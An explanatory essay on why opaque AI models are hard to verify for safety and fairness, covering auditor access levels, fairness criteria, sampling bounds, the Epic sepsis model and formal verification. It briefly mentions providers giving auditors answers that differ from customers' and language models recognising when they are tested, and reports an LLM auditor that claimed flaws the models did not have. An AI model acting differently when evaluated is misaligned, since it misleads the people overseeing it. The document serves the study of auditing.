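# Why opaque models are hard to verify for safety and fairness, and how transparency and explainability support each other

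## What makes a model opaque, and what would it mean to verify one?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to make or guide decisions about people. An AI model here is a function that a computer has learned from data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a credit score. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the person who has to assess one cannot follow how it works, because the owner keeps its workings secret, because they are too complex, or both. People often argue that nobody can verify that an opaque model is safe or fair. Whether that is true depends on what "opaque", "verify", "safe" and "fair" mean, since each word has several meanings.

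A lender might buy a credit model from a software company. An applicant fills in a form with twenty fields, such as income, existing debts and years at the current address, and the model returns "approve" or "refuse". The lender's staff and a public inspector see only the form and the decision, though the inspector may submit as many invented applications as she likes.

She can learn a fair amount this way. She can submit ten thousand applications and count the approvals for men and for women. She can also submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the answer changes, she has found a fault, and seeing inside the model would not make that finding any more certain. But if the answer stays the same in ten thousand such pairs, it could still change in a pair she has not tried. When a refused applicant asks why, the inspector has only the refusal to show. She cannot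 even tell whether it came from the model or from a fixed rule that the lender placed in front of it, such as a minimum age. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the limits of outside testing, since an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

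Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three kinds of algorithmic opacity that people conflate. First, a company or government may keep an algorithm's workings secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. Second, the reader may lack the expertise, since most people affected by an algorithm's decisions cannot read code. Third, the workings may be complex in a way specific to machine learning, where training sets the numbers inside the model to fit the data, and nothing in training arranges them in steps that match human reasoning.

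Disclosing a model's files ends the secrecy for whoever receives them, and an inspector who cannot read them can pay someone who can. Neither step makes the model less complex. Suppose the credit model adds up the results of 1,000 small decision trees, each a chart of yes-or-no questions about the application that ends in one of 64 scores. A patient person can read any single tree, but the model's answer is a sum over all 1,000. With 64,000 possible scores across the trees, even the engineer who built the model may be unable to tell Mrs Smith why she was refused.

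Having access to a model and understanding it are therefore different things, and a claim that someone "opened the black box" can mean either.

### Transparency, explainability and their neighbours

Transparency means disclosing information about a system's purpose, data, design, tests and use. Different people want different parts of this information. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that identifies people by face or fingerprint. Its users want to know why the operator collects their data, the operator wants to know how accurate the system is and how well it resists attack, and government wants to know whether the system follows the rules.

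Explainability is the degree to which someone can correctly tell people why a model gives its outputs. A loan applicant wants this to learn what she could change to qualify, and a bank executive wants it to catch defects in the credit system. Either property can exist without the other. A lender could publish all the code and records behind the thousand-tree model without helping applicants understand its decisions. Another lender could decide by five short rules and correctly tell each applicant which rule she failed to meet, but disclose nothing about its data or testing.

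Those five rules form a model simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, and Li and colleagues count linear regression, decision trees and rule lists among them. Some researchers want only these models used for high-stakes decisions. When nobody can follow a model's calculation, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterward. One common method makes many slightly altered copies of an application, collects the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to those answers, often a weighted sum of the fields. The field with the largest weight then serves as the main reason for the refusal.

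That formula is a second model that only approximates the first. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Li and colleagues describe a related measure, fidelity, which is how precisely the formula approximates the model. Fidelity is the weaker property, because a formula can closely reproduce a model's answers while relying on different fields.

Authors do not agree on the meaning of any of these terms. Li and colleagues distinguish transparency from explainability, roughly as above. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, treat them as a single requirement. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessors from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, group transparency towards users, transparency for experts and auditability under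 "transparency". The meaning of "interpretability" varies even more. Some authors use it for the property of a readable model, Casper and colleagues use it for the study of a model's internals, and a US government framework discussed again below uses it for the meaning of an output in context.

### What an auditor may see

Most of the models at issue are neural networks or, like them, turn an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every applicant. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, so they differ from one application to another. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a weight or part of the input changed slightly. With gradients, an auditor can compute which small changes to an application would do most to turn a refusal into an approval, instead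 of searching for them by trial and error.

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. Casper and colleagues sort audits by how much of this material the auditor gets. In the table, an "attack" is a search for inputs that make the system fail.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs | Run test sets; try attacks by hand or by automated search; try out attacks that worked on another, open model |
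| Grey-box | Black-box access plus limited internal information, such as output probabilities | All of that, and steer the search by how close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the model further | All of that, and use gradients in attacks; disturb the activations directly; study internal mechanisms; bring out dormant abilities by further training |
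| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents and the developer's internal test results | Examine the methods and the data; read the source code; aim new tests at what the developer's own tests missed |

Outside-the-box access does not include white-box access, because an auditor with only the documents cannot query the model. White-box access is incomplete too, since the weights alone do not show which data shaped them. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. When they wrote at the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, worked mainly with black-box access.

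### Requirements that someone could check

Verifying a model means showing, by proof or by evidence of stated strength, that it meets a stated requirement. The requirement must be specific enough that an assessor knows what would count for or against it. "Among this year's applicants, the approval rates of men and women differ by at most two percentage points" meets this standard, while "the model is fair" is too vague.

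Two fairness criteria come up constantly. Write $D=1$ when the model approves an applicant, $Y=1$ when the applicant would in fact repay, and let $A$ be the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$. The parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\text{parity gap} = P(D=1 \mid A=a) - P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

A requirement might demand that the gap be zero, or that it stay within two points either way. The other criterion, equal error rates, takes into account who would repay. It demands that the model approve would-be defaulters equally often in both groups, and refuse good payers equally often in both:

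$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

$$P(D=0 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=0 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

Li and colleagues call the principles behind these criteria independence and separation, and they note that the two cannot both hold when group membership correlates with the true outcome. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model approves a share $t$ of good payers and a share $f$ of defaulters, the same in both groups, so that error rates are equal. If a share $p_a$ of group $a$ would repay and a share $p_b$ of group $b$, then group $a$'s approval rate is $p_a t + (1-p_a) f$, and likewise for $b$. Subtracting one from the other gives

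$$\text{parity gap} = (p_a - p_b)(t - f)$$

The gap is zero only if the groups repay equally often, or if $t=f$, in which case the model approves good and bad payers at the same rate and is useless to the lender. If 80% of group $a$ and 60% of group $b$ would repay, and the model approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, it approves 76% of group $a$ and 62% of group $b$. That is a gap of 14 points, even though the error rates are equal. Li and colleagues describe a further principle, sufficiency, under which the same decision should mean the same thing in both groups. The model fails this too, since about 95% of the people it approves in group $a$ repay, compared with about 87% in group $b$.

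The conflict would arise even for a readable model, and someone has to choose a criterion before any verification can start. Checking for equal error rates also requires knowing whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, which the lender usually doesn't know. And no formula covers everything that people mean by fairness. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

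For safety, NIST borrows a definition from an international standard: a system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The conditions matter, because they fix which inputs count. Consider a car's camera system that has to detect pedestrians. One kind of requirement bounds the failure rate. If $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often each kind of scene comes up in use, the system must satisfy

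$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}(\text{failure on } x) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small number $\varepsilon$, say one in a million. Another kind demands no failure on any input in a stated set $S$:

$$\text{for every } x \in S:\ \text{no failure on } x$$

$S$ might contain every image that differs from a given street photograph by at most one level of brightness at each pixel. A system can meet the first requirement and fail the second, because a failure that almost never happens by chance may be easy to cause deliberately. If the car moves to a snowier country, $\mathcal{D}$ changes and the old failure rate may no longer apply. A result about $S$ stays true, but it covers only the images in $S$.

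Li and colleagues divide evaluations of robustness (how well a model's behaviour holds up when inputs or conditions change) into tests and mathematical verification, which provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose a test attack finds a changed image on which the system misses the pedestrian, and the change measures 5 on some scale. The smallest harmful change is then 5 or less. A mathematical proof might show that no change below 2 can cause a miss. It would remain unknown whether a change between 2 and 5 could cause one.

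### The argument that opacity blocks verification

With these definitions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety and fairness requirements cover more cases than anyone can test.
2. A model's outputs do not settle the reasons for them. Models that compute quite different things can give the same answers on every input that a tester tries.
3. Knowledge of the model's internals, or correct explanations of its decisions, would supply what the outputs leave open, and nothing else would.
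4. So a person who has neither cannot verify that the model is safe or fair.

People seldom spell out the words "and nothing else would", but the conclusion does not follow without them.

The loan form illustrates the first premise. If each of its twenty fields can take only ten values, there are $10^{20}$ possible applications, and an inspector who checked a million per second would need more than three million years to check them all. There are far more possible street images. Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". The statistical case for black-box audits depends on such an assumption, that the tested cases are a random sample from the cases that matter. Casper and colleagues add that, in practice, testers have to guess which inputs are relevant, and ordinary test sets tend to miss rare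 failures and failures that somebody planted.

Two hypothetical credit models illustrate the second premise. One refuses people with low incomes, and the other refuses people from certain postcodes. In the inspector's sample these are the same people, so the models give identical answers. But they would treat a well-paid applicant from one of those postcodes differently, and many people would call only one of the models discriminatory. Casper and colleagues write that systems can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in their underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the tests in advance can make this problem worse by adjusting the model's answers on the tested cases.

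The third premise joins two routes, and Casper and colleagues argue mainly for the one that examines the model's internals. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's habit of pandering to its user's views. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, she can train a classifier, a small separate program, to guess from the chatbot's activations which of the two the user mentioned. If no classifier can do better than chance, the activations seem not to contain the information the chatbot would need to pander. That is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations in which she found none. More generally, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that failures exist by finding them, while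 a thorough understanding of the computation can provide evidence that a kind of failure does not exist. They concede that the tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet achieved such an understanding of large models.

One way to check a model is through the explanations given to people affected by its decisions. In some jurisdictions, including the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which may entitle her to a remedy. Correct explanations of the refusals would expose the postcode rule immediately, but Casper and colleagues think that explanation methods that use only a model's outputs are often misleading.

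Casper and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than step 4. They hold that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access, and that auditors should disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results. They do not claim that black-box audits establish nothing. Not everyone accepts that looking inside is the better method. They quote Google, which argued in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

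### The claim that the properties depend on each other

People who make this argument often also claim that explainability, robustness and documentation depend on each other, so a developer who neglects one weakens the rest. They usually cite NIST's chapter, which says that transparency, explainability and interpretability "are distinct characteristics that support each other". In NIST's account, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means for the user.

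NIST says explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and lend themselves to more thorough documentation, audit and governance. Documentation in turn supports claims about performance, because NIST wants accuracy figures to be accompanied by realistic test sets and details of the test method, both included in the system's documentation. NIST also comes close to the first argument. It writes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has those qualities, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

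NIST is less specific about robustness. It lists robustness among the things that make a system valid, and treats validity as the basis for the other characteristics. It also says that the characteristics influence each other, sometimes for the worse. For example, a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get interpretability, or some interpretability to protect privacy. The chapter does not cover how robustness and explainability might support each other.

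The European counterpart is the set of ethics guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarizes them: trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven key requirements, which an assessment list helps to verify. One of these is transparency, which the group calls "closely linked with the principle of explicability" in a passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Transparency*. The group applies the requirement to the data, the system and the business models, and uses "explicability" to cover both openness about a system and explanations of what it does. Kowald and colleagues, tracing requirements back to principles of this kind, place transparency and explainability under explicability, and robustness under the prevention of harm. The European texts therefore link explanation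 fairly closely to disclosure, but link either of them to robustness only through the general idea that trustworthy AI needs all three.

The American text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is also under revision, after the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Standards Zero Drafts Pilot Project* has separate draft standards in progress for documentation, covering what developers should publish about their models and datasets, and for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A further draft on evaluation, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for public comment until 6 October 2026. It starts from the observation that requirements and evaluation methods can differ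 a great deal between fields of use.

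## How much can testing from the outside establish?

Suppose the inspector of the lender's credit model draws 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women at random and runs them through the model. It approves 60% of the men and 55% of the women, so the measured parity gap is 5 percentage points. A different sample would have given a slightly different gap. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is

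$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{1000}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{1000}}\approx 0.043$$

or about 4.3 points either way, which puts the true gap somewhere between 0.7 and 9.3 points. She can be fairly confident that the model approves men more often. She cannot yet tell whether the lender has broken a rule that allows a gap of two points.

A larger sample would settle it, but the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a margin of one point, she needs nearly 19,000 applications per group. Small subgroups are a bigger problem. Her sample might include only 50 men and 50 women who are over sixty and rent their homes. If the model approves 60% of these men and 55% of these women, the margin is about 19 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 24 points in the men's favour to 14 in the women's. The model could treat older women who rent badly without the audit showing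 it. If she checks a hundred subgroups, about five will seem to show a gap by chance even if the model has none. She can't make up for the shortage of real applications by inventing more, because the approval rate among invented people may differ from the rate among real ones.

### Bounding a failure rate

The car's pedestrian detector had to fail on at most one scene in a million. Suppose a tester runs it on $n$ independently chosen scenes and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5% is implausible, and solving for the borderline case gives

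$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. A thousand clean tests therefore bound the failure rate at about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests, all of them clean. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to reach the same bound.

This calculation does not depend on the model's internal structure. A list of five rules and a neural network with a billion weights get the same bound if their test results are the same. Testers can therefore verify that an opaque model meets a requirement about a rate, provided that the tests resemble actual use.

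Both calculations rely on a strong assumption that the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the model will meet. Suppose the tester collected all three million scenes in daylight, the car does 30% of its driving at night, and the detector fails on one night scene in a thousand. The overall failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, 300 times the supposed bound. The test cases can also fail to be independent. Three million frames are only about 28 hours of video at 30 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

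Outside auditors often can't check the assumption that their test cases match actual use. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing fairness while protecting privacy, points out that auditors who work without the company's cooperation are unlikely to know how its training data are distributed and have to make up their own queries, which can bias their estimate. Access to the model's weights wouldn't solve this, because the weights don't show how often, for example, cars meet pedestrians at night. Records of actual use would help more.

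The company can also make tests unrepresentative of ordinary use by giving an auditor different answers from the ones customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) sets out to quantify this weakness. Some language models can recognise a test even when nobody has set them up to do so.

### Averages and worst cases

The inspector can estimate an approval rate or a failure rate from a sample because it is an average over many cases. Each unseen case has very little effect on the average, and the unseen cases resemble the seen ones on the whole. A sample can't establish a worst-case requirement, such as "no failure on any image in $S$", in the same way, because one image out of trillions can violate it.

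If exactly one of the loan form's $10^{20}$ possible applications triggers an absurd decision, an inspector who tries a million different applications at random has a one in a hundred trillion chance of including it. Her estimate of the model's average behavior will still be excellent. To rule out such a decision, she would have to test every application or know something about the model that excludes failures on the applications she hasn't tested. A mathematical proof from the model's weights is meant to provide that knowledge.

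*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the two kinds of question need very different numbers of queries. Suppose one group contains a single type of applicant, whom the model always refuses, and the other contains $n$ equally common types, whom it may approve or refuse in any pattern. The parity gap is then the share of the $n$ types that the model approves. About two dozen random queries are enough to estimate that share to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence, however large $n$ is.

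Now suppose the auditor wants her estimate to stay correct even if, after the audit, the company replaces the model with any other that would have given her the same answers. Yan and Zhang call such an estimate manipulation-proof. Let $n$ be a million, and suppose she has asked about half a million types and the model has refused them all. The company can switch to a model that approves all the others, and the gap goes from 0 to 50 points without contradicting any earlier answer. To rule this out, she needs a number of queries proportional to $n$. A company can also replace its model without any dishonest intent, since companies retrain their models all the time. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies how hard it is to audit the parity gap when the owner keeps changing the model.

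### How many queries a fairness audit needs

Random sampling estimates the parity gap to within $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, which is the square-root law again. Yan and Zhang mainly ask how much an auditor can learn with fewer. She can sometimes reach the same accuracy with fewer queries if she knows what family of models the company uses and how applicants are distributed.

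Suppose she knows that the lender adds up a weighted sum of $d$ fields and approves everyone above a cutoff. She sets all the fields to a baseline and moves one of them until the decision flips, then narrows down the flipping point by repeated halving. She does this for each field in turn. The flipping points tell her where the line between approval and refusal runs, and from this she can calculate each group's approval rate without having sampled either group. Yan and Zhang prove that, when the fields follow bell curves, this takes about $d$ queries, leaving aside logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can do substantially better than

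$$\min\left(d,\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

By their query count, estimating one group's approval rate to within two percentage points would take roughly 500 queries for a model with twenty fields, compared with about 2,400 if the applications were chosen at random.

Most credit models are not weighted sums. For other families of models, let $d$ be the largest number of inputs that the family's members can label in every possible way, which measures the family's flexibility. Yan and Zhang show that when $d$ is much larger than $1/\varepsilon^2$, there are cases in which every method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, so no method does much better than random sampling. Large neural networks are that flexible. Still, the number of queries that random sampling needs does not grow with the size of the model.

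The manipulation-proof guarantee is where flexibility hurts. The best method here keeps track of every model in the family that fits the answers so far, asks the question that will narrow them down most in the worst case, and stops once all the survivors have nearly the same parity gap. For a family $\mathcal{H}$ with finitely many members, Yan and Zhang bound the number of queries by something on the order of

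$$\frac{\ln |\mathcal{H}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A family that allows every pattern of decisions on $n$ types has $2^n$ members, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to $n$, as in the example above. Finding the best next question is also computationally intractable. A randomised method is faster but needs somewhat more queries.

Queries also pose a risk to the company, because someone who collects enough answers can build a copy of the model. An auditor who finds every flipping point of a weighted sum has more or less reconstructed it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) therefore measures how many individual predictions an audit exposes. It also extends such audits to more than two groups. Its experiments include the German Credit data, with four groups defined by status and sex. Yan and Zhang's software could not run on this data because it assumes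 only two groups.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that outside testing, despite these limits, is the one form of access an auditor can't do without. They compare testing the trained model, which gives evidence about the actual system, with access to the training data, to the training procedure, and to the model's structure without its weights. Each of these other forms of access is compatible with many different trained models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who has read all the training data still doesn't know how the resulting model behaves.

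Cen and Alur also list practical advantages of black-box audits. The company reveals fewer secrets, and the auditor can test a system before launch, on situations that have not yet come up. The same audit also works for any type of model, so the auditor need not start again if a developer replaces decision trees with a neural network, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. Cen and Alur contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can misreport whom they would hire when they know they are being watched. Black-box results for AI match behaviour in practice only if the auditor gets the same model as the customers and the model treats test inputs like any others, so Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the match is guaranteed. They themselves list manipulation as an open problem.

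Their other main idea is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes one answer and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The presumption decides who carries the burden of proof. Consider the measured gap of 5 points, from 1,000 applicants per group, under a rule that allows 2. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor has to show that the true gap exceeds 2 points. A true gap of exactly 2 would produce a measured gap of 5 or more about 9% of the time, so she can't show this at the customary 5% level, and the lender passes. If the law presumes non-compliance, the lender has to show that the true gap is within 2 points, which it can't do with these figures. Even a measured gap of zero would be enough only with more than 3,200 applicants per group.

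New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Its rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify whether the audit should presume compliance or violation. If it presumes compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible. Requiring significance is also odd, because a test can give significant evidence against a presumption but never for it. However, Cen and Alur think the law requires little access to the tool. It concerns selection rates, and once the auditor knows which population to test on, it is not clear that she needs more than black-box access.

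A requirement on the largest loss over a set of inputs also fits their notation. There the difficulty with worst cases comes back.

Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum that is not always sufficient. It doesn't show whether developers followed good practice, how to repair a fault, or what the developers intended, which matters for assigning blame under much of US law. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts, and so amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made it justify that weighting. Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues mostly in how much further access they would make routine. They think that auditors often don't need the whole training pipeline, and that tailoring audits to each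 system's internals would not scale.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

The theory concerns one number at a time, but a regulator may also want to know whether anything else is wrong with the model. Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well queries can answer that question in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used records from the 19,435-patient International Stroke Trial to train eight models that predict either death alone or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months of a stroke. The models were of four kinds, from logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to neural networks, and each had 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and paralysis of an arm.

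Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each clean model, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed. One kind of flaw made the model underestimate the risk of a subgroup. Another reversed a known risk factor, so that being unconscious, for example, lowered the predicted risk. The third added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could write code to send the model any inputs, but it got back only predicted risks. It audited each model three times in separate sessions, without being told which models were flawed, and a program judged its replies by rules that Liu and Yang had set before the first session.

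It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and Liu and Yang put the 95% interval for the detection rate at 80% to 99%. A script they wrote for the purpose, also using only queries, found all 24 flaws. Its task was easier because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

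Access to weights added little, although the comparison was small. For each of the two clean neural networks, the auditor had to write a formula that reproduces the model's predictions, both with and without the weights loaded into its tool. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them. Liu and Yang did not test whether weights help to find planted flaws.

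The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed the check. Most of those described real features of the model that were smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. The auditor nearly always listed a planted flaw first, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. A hospital that didn't know whether its model was flawed would therefore have to check every report, though it could do so with more queries and without patient outcomes.

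The test conditions were probably favourable. The flaws were artificial and large. Predicted risk for the underestimated subgroups was lowered by one unit of log-odds, which turns a 20% risk into about 8%. The instructions told the auditor which three kinds of problem to look for, and Liu and Yang say that their study doesn't show what it would find without that guidance. The auditor also saw an exact risk for every patient it invented, which is much more informative than the "approve" or "refuse" that the inspector of the credit model gets.

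### Why language models are harder to test

A model with 25 inputs has 300 pairs of inputs and 2,300 sets of three. A program can vary each of these combinations while holding the other inputs fixed, which covers a good share of the ways a small model of this type can go wrong. A large language model accepts text of any length, so there is no comparable list of combinations to work through, and a harmful answer may depend on a phrase that no tester thinks to try.

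Language models' outputs are also harder to compare. A stroke model gives the same patient the same risk every time, so if the risk changes when an auditor changes one input, that input caused the change. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that the answers to two versions of a question may differ by chance alone, so an auditor has to compare the full distributions of answers to each version. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 fragments. Many of them mean the same thing in different words, so an auditor can't compare the distributions by counting exact matches.

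Rauba and colleagues get around this by sampling. They replace one word of the question with a close neighbour, collect many answers to both versions, and measure whether answers differ more between versions than within the same version. In one example, a request for legal advice, the model's answers depend on the person's name, which ought to be irrelevant. This is the same kind of paired test the inspector ran when she changed only the applicant's sex, but each pair takes many queries, and the result covers only one word in one question.

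An auditor can still estimate an average. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) audits language models that give each text a score, such as how toxic a comment is, and estimates how differently they rank texts associated with two groups. It keeps a set of simpler stand-in models that fit the answers so far, and next queries the texts on which they disagree most. It uses the stand-ins only to pick queries, because Yan and Zhang's approach would need a stand-in that reliably mimics the audited model. Once an auditor has reduced the answers to scores, the sampling theory applies to language models too. Liu and Yang's result about finding unknown faults is harder to extend to language models, for the reasons above.

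### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model, but it was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold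 they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

The team established this without the model's weights, but it did need data on outcomes, which a hospital has and a lender mostly lacks. The team also could not tell from the scores why the two results differed so much. The explanation came from knowing how Epic had built the model. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two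 sides defined sepsis differently. They therefore disagreed about what the model should detect as well as how well it worked.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's response that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses and reduce false alarms. That is true, but the model would also miss more patients with sepsis, and its AUC would stay the same because AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

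Later studies showed that results depend heavily on where the model is tested. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that relied on a test done elsewhere could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

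Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many decision trees and adjustable to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with the outside test. The new model still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

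## Can a model's weights be used to prove that it is safe or fair?

An inspector who can only query a model cannot see what it does on untested inputs. The model's weights and the network's layout together determine its output for every possible input. Formal verification uses the weights to prove mathematically that a requirement holds for all inputs in a stated set.

To attempt a proof, a program called a verifier needs the network, a set of inputs and a property that every output must have. For the car's pedestrian detector, the set could be slightly altered versions of one street photograph, and the property could be that the detector still reports the pedestrian. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A counterexample is an input from the set whose output lacks the property, which anyone can check by running the network on it once. No answer means the verifier ran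 out of time or its method was too coarse to decide.

### A network with two units

A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Many neural networks consist mostly of units like these two. Suppose that an output of 2.5 or more would be dangerous.

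The quickest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit has a maximum of 2, at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, and the second has a maximum of 1, at $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$. So $f$ is at most 3, but this doesn't rule out 2.5, and the result is inconclusive. The bound is loose because no single input maximizes both units.

Splitting the inputs into two cases gives a tighter bound. If $x_2 \le x_1$, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 2. If $x_2 > x_1$, then $2x_1 - x_2$ is less than $x_1$, so both units are at most 1. In either case $f$ is at most 2, which proves the requirement. The bound can't be improved, since $f$ equals 2 at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$. If the danger level were 1.9, that point would be a counterexample.

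No finite set of queries can prove either bound, because another network could give the same answers at every tested point and still rise to 10 between two of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states more generally that a verifier that can only make queries and must never certify a false claim needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

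An auditor who knows even a little about a model's internals can prove a bound on its output from a finite number of queries. In the example, $f$ changes by at most three times the larger of the changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the auditor knows this limit, she can query a grid of 25 points, spaced a quarter apart, and prove that $f$ never exceeds 2.375. But she would have to get the limit from the weights or trust the developer's claim.

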